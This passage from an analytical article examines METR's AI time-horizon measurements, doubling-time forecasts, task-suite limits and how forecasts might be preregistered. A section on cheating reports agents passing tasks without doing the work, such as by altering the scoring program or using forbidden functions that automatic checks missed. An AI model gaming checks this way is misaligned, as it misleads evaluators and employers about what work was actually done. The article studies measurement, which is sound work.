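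*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) improved on this by letting the curve bend. On 228 tasks and 26 agents, its predictions for held-out families beat the shared-β curve on all 12 scores it used, including versions of the Brier and log scores. The gain came largely from agents with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 took much less progress than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

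Nguyen and Fithian also found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts had the same result every time, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent. An agent tends to either always solve a given task or always fail it, so repeated attempts, like paraphrases of one prompt, add little evidence.

A prediction also depends on whose completion time defines a task's length. Kwa and colleagues tested three models on real programming issues from one of METR's repositories. The repository's maintainers fixed issues 5 to 18 times faster than outside contractors did. One issue took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 93. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, so it should usually succeed on a 5-minute task and fail on a 93-minute one. It failed all eight attempts at this issue. The contractors' times fitted the models' results reasonably well, but the test covered only a handful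 of issues from one repository.

Most of METR's tasks are tidier than real work. A program can score them, other agents don't interfere, and a single mistake seldom has serious consequences. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 features that make work messy and found that agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, so the curve is too optimistic for messy work. Performance improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier tasks, which supports the trend.

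Outside software, the time a task takes humans can be a poor predictor of whether AI will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian cite an earlier METR study in which the two correlated only weakly on video-understanding tasks, and a study by other researchers with a similar result for a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

METR has since added harder tasks and published its newest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Some abilities continued to grow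 exponentially, but success on tasks that a program can check was a poor predictor of success on tasks that require judgement.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a stronger criticism using figures from OpenAI's internal work. The length of task that OpenAI's agents completed with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. This measure is closer to what an employer wants to know. But employees choose which tasks to give agents and may choose harder ones as agents improve, which would slow the measured growth.

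### Growth of the horizon

To estimate the trend, Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the model's release date. The horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240. A forecast for a model released d days after another one is then

later horizon = earlier horizon × 2^(d/207)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 came out 273 days later, so with a doubling time of 207 days, its forecast horizon is 60 × 2^(273/207), or about 150 minutes. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. The forecast was too low by a factor of 2.1 and fell just below the interval.

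That comparison mixes two versions of the task suite. The 207 days come from the original 170 tasks, while both horizons come from a revised suite of 228. On the original suite, the two horizons were 56 and 289 minutes. Starting from 56 minutes, the forecast is 140 minutes, again too low by a factor of 2.1, so the change of suite doesn't explain the error. The fit also included o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, so it already covered a small part of the forecast period.

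Uncertainty about the starting point is a more serious problem. The interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs from 32 to 106 minutes. Starting from those values gives forecasts from 80 to 264 minutes, which overlap the interval for Opus 4.5. But comparing the intervals directly exaggerates the uncertainty, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every agent's horizon. METR therefore knows the growth between two agents better than it knows either horizon.

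Kwa and colleagues had also estimated a faster trend from 2024 models, with a doubling time of 143 days, which gives a more accurate forecast of 225 minutes. They had little confidence in this trend because it was based on so few models.

The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, strengthens the case against the 207-day trend. The trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet predicts a horizon of about 3.2 hours, but METR measured 12 hours. When METR left out the public tasks, corrected for errors in task length and tried other curves, its lowest estimate was still just over 5 hours. The trend reaches that figure only if Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was close to the top of its interval.

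Longer-range forecasts depend mostly on which years of data the forecaster fits. The table shows METR's doubling times on both suites and when each would take the horizon from 320 minutes in November 2025 to 167 hours, about a month of work.

| Models included | Original suite | Revised suite | Month-long horizon (revised suite) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | July 2028 |
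| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | February 2027 |

The first row uses the original suite's estimates for the oldest models, which METR did not retest. All three dates are earlier than Kwa and colleagues' central forecast of mid-2029. Choosing the first year after seeing the results can move the date by 17 months, so a registered forecast has to name that year.

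In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) describe a time-based split that avoids part of this problem. They fit the trend to leading models released before February 2025 and compare its predictions with later measurements. All the measurements still come from the same tasks, so including more models reduces the noise between models but not the error from an unrepresentative set of tasks.

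### When the suite has too few long tasks

A horizon of 12 hours is hard to measure with tasks that mostly take less than 8. The revised suite has 31 tasks of at least 8 hours, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. Five tasks take 16 hours or more, and none takes more than 30. In an early 2026 progress report, METR (2026) described the suite as "now nearly saturated".

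When an agent solves most of the long tasks, its results on the short ones strongly affect the horizon. METR demonstrated this by counting all of Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better. Without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve was steeper and crossed 50% success at a shorter task length.

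A few tasks can have a similar effect. METR had published about 15% of the suite, and without those tasks Opus 4.6's horizon was 7 hours and 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a few research-engineering problems on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, so the high scores may reflect a real strength that few tasks in the suite measure.

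The task lengths are also uncertain. METR calculates that 80% of its estimated lengths are within a factor of four of the true value. The longest estimates are probably too high, because overestimated tasks are more likely to end up among the longest. Correcting for this could lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, but METR is very uncertain about the size of the correction.

In March 2026 METR also fixed a mistake in its software. A penalty on β² in the fitting procedure had made the curves too shallow, which raised the estimated horizons of strong models. The fix lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. If the horizon for Opus 4.5 fell by the full 20%, from 320 minutes to 256, the forecast of 150 would be too low by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.1.

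Malo and colleagues give 17.4 hours as the largest estimate in the series, for a model released in April 2026. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable, and Malo and colleagues exclude such models when fitting the trend. That is reasonable for describing past growth, but a forecast of 30 hours can't be checked if the evaluator discards every measurement above 16 hours.

### New tasks and cheating

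METR can raise the limit by adding longer tasks, but the new suite may give different horizons for the same models. METR's January revision lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. Extrapolating the 207-day trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet underestimates GPT-5's horizon by a factor of 1.4 on the original suite and 2.1 on the revised one. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new mix of tasks and random noise, and acknowledges it had no rigid rule for selecting tasks.

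An evaluator can connect two suites by running the same agents on both, as METR did with 14 models. The evaluator has to do this while the old models are still available. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.5 could no longer be checked after a similar change in measurement procedure.

A forecaster also needs a rule for missing results. METR notes on its page of running estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it may skip some releases. Someone who predicts the horizon of "the best model of 2026" should state in advance what happens to the prediction if METR doesn't test that model.

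How cheating is scored can matter even more than the choice of tasks. An agent may pass a task without doing the work, for example by changing the program that scores it. Kwa and colleagues found that models sometimes used forbidden functions on one task in ways that automatic checks couldn't detect, though this made no meaningful difference to the results. By June 2026, however, METR's horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours depending on how cheating was scored. That 24-fold difference is about 4.6 doublings, or 20 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days.

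Counting every cheating attempt as a failure measures how often the agent does the work as instructed. That is probably the most useful figure for an employer, but it may underestimate what the agent could do if it didn't cheat. Counting these attempts as successes measures how often the agent gets a passing score. A preregistration should specify which measure it uses and how reviewers will identify cheating, since an automatic score alone can miss it.

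### A suite on which a forecast can fail

Suppose one forecaster predicts a horizon of 40 hours for the best agent released by a certain date, and another predicts 20. The evaluator needs tasks of about 40 hours to compare these forecasts. A suite whose longest task takes 8 hours is of little use, because both forecasters expect the agent to solve most of it. With β at 0.86, the first forecast implies a 50% success rate on 40-hour tasks, and the second implies 36%. With the formula and error rates from the refund example, the test needs about 100 tasks. They should come from different families, and repeated attempts don't count as extra tasks.

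One successful human attempt at every task would take about 4,000 hours in total, compared with 2,529 hours for all the human attempts in the original study. The actual total would be higher, because people often fail more than half of their attempts at long tasks. Estimating the task lengths would take less time, but the estimates can easily be wrong by more than the factor of two that separates the forecasts.

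If the rival instead predicts 10 hours, which implies a 23% success rate, about 26 tasks are enough. The evaluator can reject the 40-hour forecast if the agent solves eight or fewer of them. This would happen 4% of the time if the 40-hour forecast were right and 87% of the time if the rival's were.

The forecasters could register the number of tasks solved instead of the horizon. They would list the 26 tasks, set the scoring rules and predict 13 successes or 6. Nobody would need to fit a curve to the results, and a later correction to the software or to a task's estimated length couldn't change the outcome. They would still need the human times to describe the result as a 40-hour horizon.

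Even if the human times are accurate, a longer horizon may not mean a proportionally more capable agent. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty for AI may level off again beyond the present tasks, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes. If 20-hour and 80-hour tasks were about equally hard, a small improvement could move the horizon past 40 hours. The forecast would be correct about the horizon, but anyone who read it as predicting a large gain in ability would be wrong. Testing agents on tasks of several lengths between 20 and 80 hours would reveal the plateau, because they would succeed about equally often at every length.
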